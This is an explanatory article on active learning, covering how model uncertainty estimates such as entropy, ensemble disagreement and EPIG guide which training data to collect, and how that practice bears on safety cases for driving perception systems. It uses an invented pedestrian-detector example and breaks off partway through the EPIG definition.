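# Using model uncertainty estimates to guide which additional training data to collect

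## What the practice is and the ideas it rests on

Active learning trains a machine-learning model in rounds, using the current model to help choose which examples people label next. A label is the right answer for an example, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" for a camera frame. The method suits tasks where raw examples are easy to get but labels are not. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites an estimate that labeling speech word by word takes ten times as long as the recording itself, and labeling its individual sounds takes 400 times as long. *A tutorial on active learning* (Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) gives the example of drug design, where labeling a compound by whether it binds to a target requires a chemistry experiment.

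The model is often a learned component, which is a part of a larger system that gets its own behaviour from training on data. Its developers label examples the model is uncertain about, hoping that those labels will improve it most. An example the model already gets right for good reasons adds little to its training.

### One round, step by step

Developers start with a small labelled set and a pool, the collected examples that have no labels yet. A round then runs as follows:

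1. Train a model on all the labels so far.
2. Run the model over the pool and compute an uncertainty score for each example, a number that should be high where the model is unsure.
3. Apply an acquisition function, the rule that turns the scores (and any other criteria) into a choice of examples.
4. Have people label the chosen examples, or go out and collect more data like them.
5. Retrain on the old and new labels together.
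6. Test the retrained model on data kept out of training, then stop or go round again.

*A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) describes much the same loop, without the test. Lewis and Gale list several open problems, including how the labeller would know when to stop. The labels collected so far are a poor guide to when to stop, because the selection deliberately makes them unrepresentative.

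The obvious alternative is to label examples chosen at random, which is the baseline any other selection method has to beat. Random sampling works poorly when the class of interest is rare. Lewis and Gale point out that if one text in 1,000 belongs to that class and the budget covers 500 labels, a random sample will usually contain no members of it (the chance is about 61%). A classifier trained on such a sample cannot learn to recognise the class.

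In an invented example, a company has trained a pedestrian detector for cars on 20,000 labelled camera frames. It has 200,000 more unlabelled frames and can pay for 2,000 labels per round. Rainy nights make up 1% of the frames, and the detector gets 20% of them wrong, compared with 2% of the others. Its overall error rate is therefore 2.18%, close to the 2% it would have if it did as well on rainy nights as on other frames.

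In this invented case, the starting set holds about 200 rainy-night frames. Labelling frames at random adds about 20 more per round, so doubling the number would take ten rounds. The pool contains about 2,000 rainy-night frames, equal to one round's budget, but an uncertainty score is an imperfect way to find them. Even a score that perfectly identified the detector's mistakes would find about 400 on rainy nights and nearly 4,000 elsewhere, because the other conditions are much more common. Filling the round with a random selection of those mistakes would add roughly 180 rainy-night frames, which is nine times as many as random labelling adds but still under a tenth of the round.

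### Where the new data comes from

A stored pool is the most convenient source. Developers can score everything in it, rank the results and take the top of the list, and the inputs are real ones from the setting where the system works. But developers cannot use the pool to find a condition that nobody recorded.

With a live stream, each input arrives once, and the system must keep or discard it immediately, without ranking it against the others. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) analysed this kind of selection as a filter on a random stream of inputs. A simple filter keeps every input that scores above a fixed threshold. A stricter one requests a label only if two candidate models that both fit every label so far disagree about the new input. Settles suggests stream-based selection for devices with little memory or processing power. A car,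 for example, cannot store every frame its camera captures, but it can save those that pass the filter.

The remaining source is data that does not exist yet, which someone must gather, stage or simulate. Early researchers let the algorithm construct its own inputs. Settles recounts that when Baum and Lang tried this to train a network on handwritten characters, many of the generated images were hybrids of characters that no human could read or label. The approach worked better when the label came from an experiment. King and colleagues built a "robot scientist" that chose combinations of yeast mutant and growth medium, ran the tests and recorded whether the yeast thrived. Its materials cost a hundredth as much as those for randomly generated experiments.

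In current robotics, the new data is often a demonstration of a task. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They used uncertainty to choose the starting situations for which to request more demonstrations, so they scored the situations first and collected the training data afterwards. The company in the invented example could similarly notice that the frames its model is uncertain about mostly show wet, dark conditions, and send cars out on rainy nights.

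### Two kinds of uncertainty

A high uncertainty score is a reason to collect more data only if that data would lower it. Researchers therefore distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the input or the label.

Uncertainty is epistemic if more data can reduce it. Someone new to a town does not know whether the bakery opens on Mondays, but a few Monday visits will settle it. Uncertainty about the next roll of a fair die is aleatoric, because watching a thousand earlier rolls does not help predict it. In the invented example, the detector's trouble with ordinary pedestrians on rainy nights is plausibly epistemic, since it has seen so few of them. If two careful annotators would label a dark smear on a wet lens differently, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and collecting 500 more images of smears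 will not make any of them clearer.

In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, Dietterich (2024) gives a working definition in which epistemic uncertainty is what more data could remove while the features and the labelling process stay the same, and aleatoric uncertainty is everything else. The boundary between them therefore depends on the equipment. For example, adding a thermal camera could reveal that some smears in the images are people, which no number of extra frames from the old camera would have shown. Dietterich also notes that people argue a good deal about the distinction, and that some epistemic uncertainty always remains in a world that keeps changing.

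"Everything else" is a broad category. It takes in the errors of a model too simple for its task, which more data will not cure either. Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan (1996), in *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, keep that part separate. For a model that predicts a number, they split the expected squared error at a given input into three terms:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

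Noise is the scatter in the true answers, and it depends on neither the model nor the training data. Bias is the gap between the true average answer and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance is how much the prediction would change from one training set to another. Of the three, variance is the one that well-chosen data reduces most directly, and it is the closest to epistemic uncertainty in the active learning sense.

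### Why choosing can beat chance

Suppose 1,000 points lie in order along a line. Every point below some boundary has the label 0, and every point above it has the label 1. The task is to find the boundary with as few labels as possible.

The boundary between the 0s and the 1s could be in any of 1,001 places among the 1,000 points, counting the two ends. The developers first label the middle point. If its label is 1, the boundary lies below it and the upper half needs no further labels; if it is 0, the lower half needs none. They then repeat this on the remaining half. Each label halves the possibilities, and since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, ten labels are enough to find the boundary and infer the other 990. Ten labels at random points would on average leave about a sixth of the line undecided. Finding the exact boundary requires labels on the two points either side of it, and it takes about 700 random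 labels to have an even chance of including both.

Dasgupta and Langford state the general case in terms of ε, the error rate that the developers will accept. Labelling randomly chosen examples takes about 1/ε labels, while binary search takes about log(1/ε). Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore requires ten times as many labels with random selection, but only three or four more with binary search.

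The same puzzle appears in the guessing game high-low, which *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) used to explain where the gain comes from by measuring how much information each label provides. A label at the midpoint of the remaining interval always provides one bit, because both answers are equally likely. A random label provides information only if it falls inside that interval. As the interval shrinks, random labels yield less and less information on average, and most end up confirming what earlier labels already implied.

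All this assumes that no label is wrong and that a single clean boundary exists. Real tasks break both assumptions.

Noise does its damage quickly. One wrong answer at the midpoint sends the search into the wrong half, and every later label goes to waste there. Repeating queries guards against this but costs labels. Suppose the best available rule still errs on a share ν of cases. For a well-studied family of algorithms, Dasgupta and Langford give a number of labels sufficient to come within ε of that rule, up to constant factors:

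θ · (d·log²(1/ε) + d·ν²/ε²)

Here d measures how rich the set of candidate rules is, and θ measures how widely the nearly-best rules disagree. The logarithmic term reflects the saving from binary search. The other term grows as 1/ε², as it does in ordinary training, and becomes the larger of the two once the developers want ε well below ν. No algorithm avoids that growth on every distribution of data. The exponential saving therefore holds while the model is making errors that are easy to fix, and fades as its error rate approaches the level of noise in the labels.

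Choosing which examples to label can still help when the data are noisy. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) drops the assumption that a perfect rule exists, and gives a method whose label count stays within a modest factor of the best possible. For binary search with adversarial noise, it comes very close to the optimum. Settles gives an example with 400 points from two slightly overlapping clouds. A simple classifier reached 70% accuracy when trained on 30 labeled points chosen at random, and 90% when trained on 30 chosen for their uncertainty.

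A wrong model class, one that does not contain the true rule, is harder to notice. Dasgupta and Langford describe data in four clumps along a line, holding 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the points. An algorithm that always queries the point nearest its current boundary settles on a rule with 5% error, even with unlimited labels, although a rule with 2.5% error is available. This happens because the labeled points become concentrated around its initial boundary and no longer represent the full data.

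Even clean labels and a correct model class do not guarantee the easy case. *Activized Learning* (2011) compares thresholds with intervals, where the positive points sit together somewhere in the middle of the line. Binary search can't start until a positive point has been found, so the strategy described there uses up to half its labelling budget looking for one. In the invented example, the company can skip most of that search because its starting set already contains 200 rainy-night frames, but it would still have to search for a hazard that appears in none of its labelled frames.

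### The first methods

Statisticians had long studied how to pick the most useful experiments, a field called optimal experimental design, before machine learning researchers took up the idea. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, applied a version of it to learning algorithms by estimating how informative each candidate measurement would be and choosing the one expected to be most informative. He derived three criteria, depending on what the experimenter wants information about. All three assume that the set of candidate models is correct, which he conceded "may prove to be their main weakness".

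Computing how much a query would narrow down the candidates is impractical for most models. Seung and colleagues instead trained a committee of several models on the same labels, drawing each at random from the models that fit those labels, and chose the input that split the committee evenly. Disagreement suggested that the existing labels did not settle the answer. In their two toy problems, error fell exponentially with the number of queries, but much more slowly with random examples. They also noticed that as the models improve, they disagree less often, so the wait for a useful input grows in inverse proportion to the error.

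Lewis and Gale doubted that the committee result would hold in practice, because it assumed noise-free data, a perfect classifier and random draws from all the models that fit the data. They called these conditions "problematic for real world tasks". Their alternative, uncertainty sampling, used a single classifier that outputs a probability, and selected for labelling the texts whose probability was closest to 0.5. They knew that a single model tends to understate its uncertainty, but the method needed little computation, and on news headlines it matched random selection with up to 500 times fewer labels.

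Cohn and colleagues looked for the example whose label would most reduce the model's variance across all the inputs it was likely to receive, rather than the example on which the model was least sure, as Lewis and Gale had done. These can be different examples, since an odd input may be very uncertain but have no bearing on any other. They tested the method on a simulated two-joint robot arm, using a model that predicted the position of the arm's tip from its joint angles. At each step, the program drew 64 candidate pairs of angles, estimated how much variance would remain after trying each, and picked the pair that would leave the least. With one of their two types of model, the squared error stayed at about a third of what random selection gave. The method assumed that bias was negligible, and they warned that it could lead to significant errors where that was untrue.

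## Why collecting data where a model is unsure can make it safer

Early research on active learning aimed to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. Developers of cars, medical devices and other safety-critical systems have another reason to label the cases a model is unsure about: they may find dangerous errors, and fix them, before anyone relies on the system. The argument has four steps:

1. A learned component's training data act as its specification.
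2. Gaps in the data cause errors.
3. High epistemic uncertainty can show where the gaps are.
4. Filling the gaps removes errors before deployment.

Each step depends on an assumption that can fail.

### The steps and what they assume

Engineers of ordinary software write down what each part must do and check the code against that description. Nobody can write such a description of how a pedestrian looks in an array of pixels, so developers supply examples instead. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) therefore treats the training examples as the component's specification. This specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect every combination of inputs, such as camera images and laser scans. Safety then depends on the model responding smoothly, so that an input between training examples gets a response between their labels.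 For example, a detector trained on light rain and heavy rain should cope with moderate rain. The report warns that this smoothness is hard to achieve with some learning algorithms.

Much of a network's behavior also depends on its architecture and training method rather than on the data. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2024) note that two networks can do equally well on their loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) and still have completely different weaknesses.

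In one example, a detector encounters a road sign that requires drivers to stop but is unlike any sign in its training data. Because of this gap, it fails to recognise the sign, and the car may drive on. If it instead mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the car still stops and the error causes no harm.

Missing data is only one cause of errors, though. The National Academies committee lists others: images can be ambiguous, annotators can draw a box in the wrong place, and a model can learn to rely on a false clue. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for bears. Collecting more pictures of bears in snow would not have helped. The argument holds only if the errors that matter come from missing data, which developers have to check case by case.

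The approach also assumes that a model is uncertain about inputs its training data doesn't cover. There is some reason to expect this, since models that fit the same labels can disagree about an unfamiliar input, as in query by committee. But in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) point out that the models in an ensemble (several models trained for the same task) may all give the same wrong answer, and that nobody can verify that their disagreement will be informative for a given input. When the models agree on a wrong answer, the measured uncertainty is low, so a search for uncertain inputs misses the error.

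Finally, filling a gap helps only if the new labels are right and the model can learn from them without getting worse elsewhere. Abrecht and colleagues warn that extra data for under-represented cases may affect performance on the others. In the invented example, suppose labelling more rainy-night frames cuts the pedestrian detector's error rate on those frames from 20% to 10%, but raises it on all other frames from 2% to 2.2%. Over the 200,000 frames in the pool, the detector would make 200 fewer errors on rainy nights and about 400 more in other conditions. The car would be safer only if the errors avoided were, on average, more than about twice as harmful as the errors added.

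### Risk, harm and missing knowledge

That comparison needs a definition of safety that takes harm into account. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) adapt one from engineering, defining safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. An outcome counts as a harm only if its severity for people passes some threshold. Risk is the expected severity, which engineers can calculate when they know the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty arises when they don't know the probabilities, or know them only in part, because they lack knowledge that someone could in principle obtain.

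Ordinary training deals with risk alone. It looks for the model h with the lowest average loss over m labelled examples:

average loss = (1/m) · Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and L measures how far the model's output is from that label. Because this is an average, a rare condition has little effect on it. In the invented example, rainy nights supply only about 1% of the terms. L also usually doesn't depend on whether a mistake could kill someone.

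Varshney and Alemzadeh describe two ways training examples can fall short. They may come from a different setting than the one where the system will be used, or they may come from the right setting but include none of its rarest conditions. With no data from those conditions, the model's output there may still be right, but it depends entirely on the model's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into that type of model.

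Random collection lowers the average loss but leaves regions with almost no training data nearly empty, so developers cannot rely on it to make a component safe. To reduce epistemic uncertainty, they have to collect examples from those regions deliberately, and an uncertainty score is one way to find them.

The definition also implies that this effort is sometimes unnecessary. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count a badly chosen advertisement as a safety issue, because it does no severe and immediate harm. Developers can also train advertising systems on billions of data points, which leaves little epistemic uncertainty. Surgical robots, by contrast, can do severe harm, and their training data often come from a narrow set of tasks, such as elementary suturing gestures performed by well-trained surgeons, that may not represent a real operation. In the applications that Varshney and Alemzadeh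 consider, severe potential harm and high uncertainty tend to occur together, so guided collection is most justified where data are hardest to get.

They also warn about which uncertainty score to use. Many methods, including Lewis and Gale's uncertainty sampling, treat a classifier as least confident near its decision boundary, the line where it switches from one answer to another. That is reasonable where there are many examples on both sides of the line, but where there are none, inductive bias determines the line's position. An input there can lie far from the line, and so look certain, even though the model has no examples to support its answer.

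Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features. They encountered such a case in a project to predict which IBM employees would resign. An employee in Australia had gone 17 years without a promotion, and nobody else in the data was similar. Collecting more data like this was unrealistic because it would have meant hiring a few hundred people and not promoting them for 17 years.

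### Deciding what to collect

The National Academies committee describes a procedure for developers who can get more data. The developers first divide the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, into scenarios. For a car, one scenario might be a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, with the weather and any parked vehicles specified. For each scenario and each learned component, the developers then state how much training data they need and how it must vary.

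Developers also set an accuracy target, weighing the money spent on data against the money spent on handling the component's errors elsewhere in the system. The target can be stricter in scenarios where an error would do more harm. Setting targets by scenario departs from the usual machine learning practice of drawing training and test data from a single fixed distribution. If developers choose the mix of data deliberately, training is less likely to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones.

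When a component misses its target, the committee wants developers to split the error into its epistemic and aleatoric parts before collecting more data. It prefers to estimate the epistemic part with ensembles or Bayesian methods, which keep track of many possible models at once. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, can also help. If accuracy is still rising at the right-hand end of the curve, more data should improve it further.

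In the invented example, the company could retrain its detector with 50, 100 and then all 200 of its labelled rainy-night frames. Suppose the error rates on rainy nights are 31%, 25% and 20%. Each doubling of the data removes about a fifth of the errors. If that continued, the company would reach a 10% error rate with about 1,600 labelled rainy-night frames. That is 1,400 more than it has labelled, and the pool contains about 2,000. If the three error rates were instead 21%, 20% and 20%, it would be a mistake to use most of a round's labels on rainy nights.

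A flat curve suggests one of the other causes, such as the sensor, the labelling or a model too simple for the task. Developers cannot remove all uncertainty. For example, a car's cameras cannot see round a corner or behind another vehicle, so the car has to drive in a way that allows for what might be there.

Planning which data to collect is still difficult. The first gap on the National Academies committee's research agenda is the need for better tools to specify data requirements and collect data that meet them. The committee describes data collection as an iterative process in which developers collect some data, study how the data vary, and use the result to decide what to collect next. It also wants developers to combine this bottom-up study of the data with a top-down analysis of the operating domain. Uncertainty scores belong to the bottom-up part and depend on what the developers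 have already recorded.

### The outer loop

New things keep appearing on public roads, so no catalogue of scenarios will be complete for a system that operates there. The National Academies committee therefore requires an "outer loop". If a new kind of vehicle comes onto the market, for example, the system has to detect that it has encountered something novel. Its developers then identify the novelty, gather training data and separate verification data for it, and retrain the perception component. They may also need to change the path-planning software, since recognising the new vehicle is of limited use if the planner cannot predict how it will move.

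A round of active learning covers the scoring, collecting and retraining parts of the outer loop, but it can run entirely before release and usually leaves the rest of the system alone. The outer loop continues for as long as the system is in use, and it needs an organisation that will keep funding it. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports that Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, said the loop needs human organisational processes as well as automated ones. He also complained that training data are often a side effect of ordinary business, with little connection to the place where the system will be used.

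In this loop, the system must encounter a new situation before anyone can collect data about it, and novelty detectors miss some new situations. A car therefore needs some protection on the first encounter, and data collected afterwards cannot provide it.

### Before release and on the road

Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) draw the relevant distinction in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*. Both worked in the German car industry and were dissatisfied with research papers that gave safety as the reason for estimating uncertainty without explaining the connection.

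Safety engineers have two ways of dealing with failures. Design-time measures, such as redundant parts or thorough testing, are taken before the system goes into use and reduce the number of failures. Run-time mechanisms detect a failure when it happens and limit its consequences, but they do not make the component fail less often.

Aravantinos and Schlicht place uncertainty with the run-time mechanisms. This is slightly odd, because engineers normally rely on run-time diagnostics for random hardware faults, and a neural network is software. Software fails systematically, meaning that the same input gives the same wrong output every time, so engineers find the bug and fix it. But a network may detect a pedestrian in one image and miss the same pedestrian in another after a slight movement, and nobody can predict which image will cause the failure. To engineers this looks much like a random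 hardware fault, so a high uncertainty score could serve as the run-time diagnostic.

To use an uncertainty score to detect faults, developers first have to list the faults that matter, such as "pedestrian mistaken for a car". They then choose a threshold for the score and measure the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of those faults that the score detects. The exact value of the score is unimportant, because a fault is either present or absent.

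Guided collection instead uses the same kind of score to make the next version of the component fail less often. Under Aravantinos and Schlicht's definition, this is a design-time measure. Abrecht and colleagues write that developers can use uncertainty during development or in operation, depending on how much computing it takes and whether people need to analyse the results.

A car on the road needs the uncertainty score almost immediately, and a false alarm may make it brake for no reason. But developers in the laboratory can leave a slow ensemble running overnight, and a false alarm only means that they label one example unnecessarily.

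However, both uses miss the same errors, those that the score doesn't flag. In the invented example, the detector makes 400 errors on the 2,000 rainy-night frames. If the score flags 300 of those errors, its diagnostic coverage is 75%. The company labels more frames like the flagged ones and retrains, and the errors fall to 200. In the worst case, all the errors that disappeared were of the kind the score could flag, so the 100 it missed remain and coverage drops to 50%. The detector then makes half as many errors, but 100 still reach the rest of the car without a warning.

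The real result would probably be better than this, because frames from the same dark, wet streets should also help with some of the unflagged errors. Still, developers need to measure the coverage again after each retraining. They also should not count the two uses of one score as independent safeguards, because both fail on the same inputs. Aravantinos and Schlicht note that redundancy reduces failure rates only when the parts fail independently.

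### What it can add to a safety case

Aravantinos and Schlicht have a more basic objection to calling neural networks safe. A network is a small part of a car, and "the entire system is safe or not". Safety engineers start with hazards to the whole vehicle. They use these to derive safety goals, each with an integrity level from A to D that determines how much rigour it needs, and then an architecture that can meet the goals. They set requirements for a network only after these steps.

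Reducing the detector's errors may therefore not make the car safer. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) distinguish an error, a measurable malfunction of the network, from a failure, a malfunction of the whole driving system. Many errors never lead to failures. In the invented example, halving the detector's misses on rainy nights would change little if the car also had a radar and a thermal camera that reliably caught the pedestrians the detector missed, but it would change a great deal if the detector were the only part able to recognise a person in the dark.

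George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, said in the webinar Frueh reports on that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% performance, while engineers of safety-critical systems would like an error rate of 10⁻⁹. Going from 20% to 10% on rainy nights is a real improvement, but 10% is still a hundred million times that target, and no plausible amount of labelling will close the gap. Most of the safety has to come from the rest of the system, through other sensors, backup strategies and slower driving when the view is poor.

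Collecting data where a model is unsure can contribute evidence to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) distinguishes confidence in the argument's context, in its evidence and in the reasoning that connects them. Any remaining doubt is an "assurance deficit". Guided collection can reduce a deficit in the evidence about training data. For example, developers could support a claim that the data cover night driving in rain by presenting the conditions in which uncertainty was high, the examples they then collected, and the error rates before and after, measured on data kept out of training.

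A record of the weaknesses that additional data did not fix may be as valuable as the fixes. If the model's uncertainty and errors on rainy nights stay high after several rounds of data collection, the company can remove rainy nights from the operating domain and prevent the car from driving itself in them.

Developers cannot present low uncertainty across the whole pool as proof that no gaps remain, because the scores come from the model whose reliability is in doubt, and the pool doesn't include cases that nobody recorded.

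### What the standards require

The car industry has gone furthest in writing rules about this. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for its situation. A detector that misses pedestrians in the rain is a typical case. Abrecht and colleagues explain that clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in the field for new risks. They add that there will always be some gap between the collected data and the operating domain, and that analysing and reducing it is an important part of safety engineering. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, lists the standard's annex on the implications for machine learning among the relevant rules.

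A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a separate clause on data and sets out a life cycle for datasets. Developers analyse how a dataset could contribute to hazards, derive requirements from that analysis, design and build the dataset, verify and validate it, and then maintain it. No heading in the final draft's table of contents mentions active learning, but it would fit easily under dataset maintenance or the section on iterative development, as one of several ways to find out what is missing.

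Companies and standards bodies have begun to work out what this means in practice. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to an object detector and leads up to an assurance argument. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, combines the dataset life cycle with an "AI Data Flywheel". Outside the car industry, *Article 10* of the EU AI Act requires identifying data gaps that prevent compliance with the law.

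Requiring people to look for gaps in the data is easier than finding them. Safety engineers commonly check training data for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Completeness is the hardest because the number of possible combinations multiplies with each added factor. Suppose the company in the invented example distinguishes six kinds of weather, five levels of light, five distances, four degrees to which the pedestrian is hidden, and ten types of clothing and posture. That makes 6,000 combinations, or about three labelled frames for each. Adding one more factor with five levels makes 30,000 combinations, but the company has only 20,000 labelled frames, so at least a third of the combinations must have none. In 2020, Sämann and colleagues knew of no solid way to measure how well a dataset covers the possible inputs.

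An uncertainty score can help with a table like this in two ways. First, many of the empty cells are harmless, since a detector that works in light rain at 20 metres and at 40 metres will probably work at 30. Low uncertainty in such a cell is a reason, though a weak one, to label data from elsewhere instead. Second, the score can be high for frames in a cell that already has many examples, because they vary in a way the table leaves out. If the company found that its detector had high uncertainty about people carrying umbrellas, it could add umbrellas to the table.

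## Measuring how unsure the model is

Most uncertainty scores are calculated from a classifier's output probabilities, such as 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "no pedestrian" on a camera frame.

### Scores from a single model

Write p(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to label y on input x, and call the most probable label y₁ and the runner-up y₂. Three scores are in common use:

least confidence = 1 − p(y₁|x)

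margin = p(y₁|x) − p(y₂|x)

entropy = −Σ p(y|x) · log₂ p(y|x)

Least confidence is the probability that the model's answer is wrong, if its probabilities are accurate. Unlike the other two scores, margin is smaller when the model is more uncertain. Entropy, measured here in bits, takes every label into account. It is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1 bit when two labels have 0.5 each.

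With two labels, the three scores rank the pool identically, because each depends only on how far the probability is from 0.5. The rankings can differ when there are more labels. If the company in the invented example adds a third label, "cyclist", one frame might get probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and another 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Least confidence and margin both rank the first frame as more uncertain. Entropy ranks the second higher, at 1.50 bits against 1.37, because its probability is spread more evenly over all three labels. Margin therefore suits tasks where the main difficulty is telling two similar labels apart.

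None of these scores accounts for how bad an error would be, which a loss function measures. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, given the model's probabilities. If the loss is the squared error of a numerical prediction, this uncertainty is the variance. If the task is to output probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, it is the entropy. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider family of losses, so the choice between entropy and variance follows from the choice of loss.

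For a car, some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose, in the invented example, that failing to brake for a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, braking has an expected loss of 1 − p and driving on has an expected loss of 100p. If uncertainty is measured by the expected loss of the better action, it is highest where the two losses are equal, at p = 1/101. A frame with about a 1% chance of containing a pedestrian is then the most uncertain, although its uncertainty is low by the three standard scores. This measure is useful only if the model's small probabilities are accurate.

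A single probability also does not show whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% with too little data to trust that figure.

### Disagreement between models

Developers can compare the outputs of several models to tell whether an input is ambiguous or the models haven't learned enough about it. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the models to doctors who see the same patient. If every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis, the case itself may be unclear. If the doctors give confident but contradictory diagnoses, at least some of them lack knowledge.

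The usual way to measure such disagreement is to subtract one entropy from another. If pₘ is the set of probabilities from member m of an ensemble, and H is entropy, then:

mutual information = H(mean of the pₘ) − mean of the H(pₘ)

The first term is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the members' individual uncertainty. The difference is the uncertainty due to disagreement between members. Researchers often call this the BALD score, after "Bayesian active learning by disagreement", a method Houlsby and colleagues published in 2011.

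Mutual information measures how much learning one unknown would, on average, reveal about another. Developers want to know how much the label of x would reveal about which member is right, but computing this directly would require retraining the model on each possible label. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so they can instead compute how much knowing the right member would reveal about the label. This is much easier because it needs only the members' current outputs.

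The table shows the calculation for three invented frames and an ensemble of four members.

| Frame | Members' probabilities of "pedestrian" | Entropy of the mean (bits) | Mean entropy of members (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Frame A could be the dark smear on a wet lens, which no member can classify. Frame B could be a person with an umbrella, whom only two of the four members recognise. The mean probability is 0.5 for both, so entropy, least confidence and margin rank them equally, while mutual information selects B. If one of the 0.05 predictions for frame B were 0.10, the entropy of B's mean prediction would fall to 0.9995 bits. Entropy would then select A, even though its label may teach the model nothing.

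None of the uncertainty scores selects frame C, because all four ensemble members confidently predict that it shows a pedestrian. Leaving it out is correct if it does show one, but if it doesn't, all four members have made the same error and the scores miss it.

A value of zero for frame A does not prove that the image is ambiguous. Dietterich points out that many learning algorithms tend to output a constant, such as equal probabilities for all labels, far from their training data. Four members that were not trained on anything like frame A could therefore all output 0.5, giving a value of zero even though the cause is a lack of data. He suggests instead measuring the distance from the input to the nearest training examples. This works well with hand-designed features but less well with features learned by a network, because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task.

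### Where the members come from

The most direct way to get members is to train a deep ensemble, which means training the same network several times on the same data, starting from different random weights. With five members, training and prediction each take five times as much computation. In a variant called bagging, each member trains on its own random resample of the data, which usually makes the members more diverse. Some models already contain an ensemble, such as a random forest, in which each decision tree can serve as a member.

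Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's connections on each pass. If developers leave it on during prediction and run the same input many times, each pass acts as a slightly different member of an ensemble. In Dietterich's example of 50 passes, training takes little more computation than usual, but prediction takes 50 times as much. He also notes that the method may underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

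A Bayesian last layer takes even less computation at prediction time. Developers keep all the network's layers fixed except the last, and replace that layer's single set of weights with a probability distribution over many plausible sets. They then run the earlier layers, which take most of the computation, once per input and sample as many last layers as they like. The weakness is that all the sampled layers share the same learned features. If the earlier layers discard the information that distinguishes a person in a rain cape from a bin bag, no last layer can recover it, and the sampled layers' predictions will agree.

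In the invented example, scoring all 200,000 frames in the pool takes one million passes with an ensemble of five, ten million with 50-pass dropout and 200,000 with a Bayesian last layer. The ensemble also needs five training runs in every round, while the other two need one each. How the methods rank on total compute depends on how much compute a training run takes compared with a pass over the pool.

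Disagreement between ensemble members also depends on how developers train them. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, trained ensembles of eight small networks on a problem where the true mutual information was always 0.53 bits. The measured disagreement fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 bits after 30,000, because the members converged on the same hedged prediction. Young also found that in linear models with more parameters than training examples, the variance between members depended on the size of the random starting weights, which developers choose for other reasons.

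In the linear case under Young's assumptions, the estimate is wrong by the same factor for every input, so it would still rank the inputs correctly. The collapse to near zero is a more serious problem for data selection, since differences that small may be mostly noise. A fall in disagreement from one round to the next does not prove that the new labels helped, particularly if developers also changed the training settings.

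### What a label teaches about the inputs that matter

Mutual information with the model's parameters also has a weakness, because it includes information about the parameters that is useless for the task. For example, labeling a frame from inside a car wash may make ensemble members agree without improving the detector on any road.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model has to predict values between 0 and 1 but can request measurements anywhere on the number line. As the measurements become more numerous and more distant, the BALD score grows without limit, while the information gained about the predictions of interest falls to zero.

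Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It needs a sample of target inputs, which represent the conditions in which people will use the model. For a candidate x with unknown label y, and a target x* with unknown label y*:

EPIG(x) = average over targets x* of the mutual information between y and y*

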